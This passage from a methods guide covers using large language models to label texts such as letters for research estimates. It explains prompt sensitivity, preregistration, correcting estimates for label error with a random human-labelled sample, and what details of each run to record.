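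Two smaller results show the same sensitivity in the estimates. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeated an earlier study of a literacy programme's effect on pupils' science essays, using eight different models to score them. The estimated effect was 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 with Gemma 3 27B. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring the clauses of a prompt moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

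Researchers can use the development set as a defence by choosing a prompt for its agreement with gold labels before running any analysis of men's and women's letters. This protection is limited, since picking the best-performing model this way cut Baumann and colleagues' error rate by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. They therefore also recommend publishing the analysis plan and the list of prompts in advance, and reporting results from every combination tried.

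Publishing an annotation plan in advance gives weaker protection than it does in an experiment with new participants, because the researcher can run the model before publishing the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the prompt and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested the idea on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often the second of two ordinary days in a food diary had fewer calories (half the time). In about 73% of cases, a configuration that produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next. In a trial they registered themselves, six of seven false results disappeared.

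Chance probably explains part of this. For the diaries, Thomas and colleagues counted 53 out of 100 as a false result, and a model that guessed would score at least that high about three times in ten. An annotation project would also have to wait for a new model to be released and then validate it on the project's gold labels. The idea is most useful when the finding is surprising and there are few gold labels.

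### How label errors distort an estimate

Even a prompt chosen honestly makes mistakes, and they carry over into any figure based on its labels. In the earlier table of 100 letters, the human found 20 requests and the model 25. The model's sensitivity, its recall for yes, is 15/20 = 0.75. Its specificity, the share of no letters that it labels no, is 70/80 = 0.875. If π is the true share of requests, the share that the model reports is

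$$m = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

With π = 0.20, this is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Solving for π turns the reported share back into the true one:

$$\pi = \frac{m + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.25 + 0.875 - 1}{0.75 + 0.875 - 1} = \frac{0.125}{0.625} = 0.20$$

Medical researchers were already correcting for screening errors in 1970. The correction is uncertain because the two rates it uses are estimates. Specificity here was estimated from 80 letters, with a margin of error from roughly 0.80 to 0.95. The same calculation would put the true share at 9% with the lower value and 29% with the higher.

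Labeling errors can distort comparisons between groups in two ways. If the model has the same error rates for both groups, it multiplies the difference between them by the denominator, 0.625, so a true gap of 20% against 30% becomes 25% against 31%. If the error rates differ, the model can report a gap that does not exist. Suppose men and women both write requests in 20% of their letters, but the model's specificity is 0.875 for women's letters and 0.95 for men's. It will then report 25% for women and 19% for men. With 5,000 letters from each group, that false difference is highly statistically significant, and adding more letters would make it more so. An overall accuracy score would not reveal the problem, so the researcher needs error rates for each group.

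### Correcting estimates with a random human sample

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a more general correction called design-based supervised learning. It requires model labels for every text and human labels for a random sample, and the researcher must know each text's chance of being sampled. In a simulation where the model's labels were 90% accurate, analysing them without correction gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value 40% of the time.

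The method replaces each text's label with a corrected value, or pseudo-outcome:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here ĝ is the best guess at text i's gold label, based on the model's label and any other known facts about the text. R is 1 if a human labelled the text and 0 otherwise, Y is the human label, and π_i now stands for the text's chance of being in the human sample. For texts that no human labelled, the second term is zero, so the method uses the guess unchanged. For texts that a human did label, the method adds the error of the guess, multiplied by the number of texts that the sampled text represents.

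Suppose the 100 letters in the table are a random sample of the 10,000, so π_i is 0.01. Suppose also that the model labels 2,500 of the 10,000 "yes". In the simplest version, the guess is the model's label.

| Letters | Number | Pseudo-outcome of each |
|---|---|---|
| Not read by a human | 9,900 | The model's label, 1 or 0 |
| Read, and the model was right | 85 | The model's label, 1 or 0 |
| Read, and the model missed a request | 5 | 0 + 100 × (1 − 0) = 100 |
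| Read, and the model raised a false alarm | 10 | 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99 |

The individual values make no sense as labels, but they add up to 2,000, which is 20% of the letters. A researcher can also use them in a regression in place of the labels, for instance to compare women and men, and the errors cancel in the same way within each group. This works however biased the model is, because the researcher can estimate the bias from the random sample.

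Good demonstrations can make the final estimate more precise by making the model more accurate. With only the 100 human labels, the margin of error on the 20% would be 7.8 points. Using the model's labels as well, with ĝ for each model label set to the share of human yes labels among the letters given that label, reduces the margin to about 6.4 points, as much as roughly 50 extra human labels would. If the model had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.975, the margin would be a little over three points, and its labels would be worth several hundred human ones. Egami and colleagues found that on Congressional bills, their method's typical error was 14% lower than with human labels alone when the model had a zero-shot prompt, and 31% lower when the prompt had five examples.

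They also estimated category shares on existing annotation datasets, using 100 human labels and zero-shot labels from an open model. The table shows two of these datasets. Typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points, and coverage is how often the 95% interval contained the true share.

| Estimate based on | Misinformation: error | Misinformation: coverage | Emotion: error | Emotion: coverage |
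|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 9.2 | 0.6% | 2.9 | 67.2% |
| Human labels only | 5.0 | 94.8% | 3.7 | 94.2% |
| Both, with the correction | 4.3 | 96.2% | 3.2 | 94.0% |

On the emotion data, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error because they covered about 500 texts instead of 100 and their bias was small. But their intervals were far too narrow, and a researcher without human labels would not know whether the bias was small.

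Baumann and colleagues found corrections less useful. The methods they tested brought false positives down towards the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. Analysing 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall error rate of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used a model. Their datasets had at most 10,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels covered a large share of the data, and the model had less to add than it would in a collection of a million letters. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared Egami and colleagues' method with the related prediction-powered inference, and found that choosing between such methods involves a trade-off between bias and variance when expert labels are few.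 Both methods are available as free software, in the R package dsl and the Python package ppi_py respectively.

For the newspaper project, the 400 test letters can serve as the human sample if the researcher drew them at random from the collection. The development letters are unsuitable because the researcher chose the prompt partly for its performance on them, which makes the model's errors look too small. The sample does not represent letters added to the collection later, so those need their own sample.

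All of this assumes that each letter has one right label. When some letters don't, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 18% of letters are clear requests and the coders judge that another 8% could reasonably be labeled either way, the share of requests lies between 18% and 26%. To avoid having people read every letter, Nakamura and colleagues first guess which letters are ambiguous from disagreement among several models, then correct that guess with a random sample that people have judged.

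### What to record

The list below draws on the template from Thomas and colleagues, the logging advice of Fang and colleagues and the reporting standards of Baumann and colleagues, which overlap a good deal. It also draws on the details that changed labels in earlier experiments.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider or hardware, dates of the runs |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, token limit, reasoning setting, number of texts per request |
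| Prompt | The full text as sent, with every example, its label and its position |
| Retrieval, if used | The frozen pool, the encoder's version, the rule for ordering examples |
| Reading the answers | The valid outputs, the parser, the rule for rerunning or dropping invalid answers, and their share |
| Human labels | Both coders' original labels, their agreement before discussion, and how the texts were sampled |
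| Selection | Every prompt and model tried, the development scores, and the rule for choosing |
| Test result | The table of human against model labels, scores per category with margins, and consistency across runs and example sets |
| Estimates | Both the uncorrected and the corrected figures |

Fang and colleagues recommend logging each request and answer automatically, since small prompt revisions are easy to forget. The logs may contain personal data or copyrighted text, so someone has to check them before release. They also warn against publishing the texts and gold labels before the annotation is finished, because a later model could be trained on them and get inflated scores.

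Even with a complete record, researchers can't rerun a commercial model that the provider has changed or withdrawn. If other researchers must be able to regenerate the labels, an open-weight model with archived weights is the safer choice, even if it scores a point or two lower on the development set.
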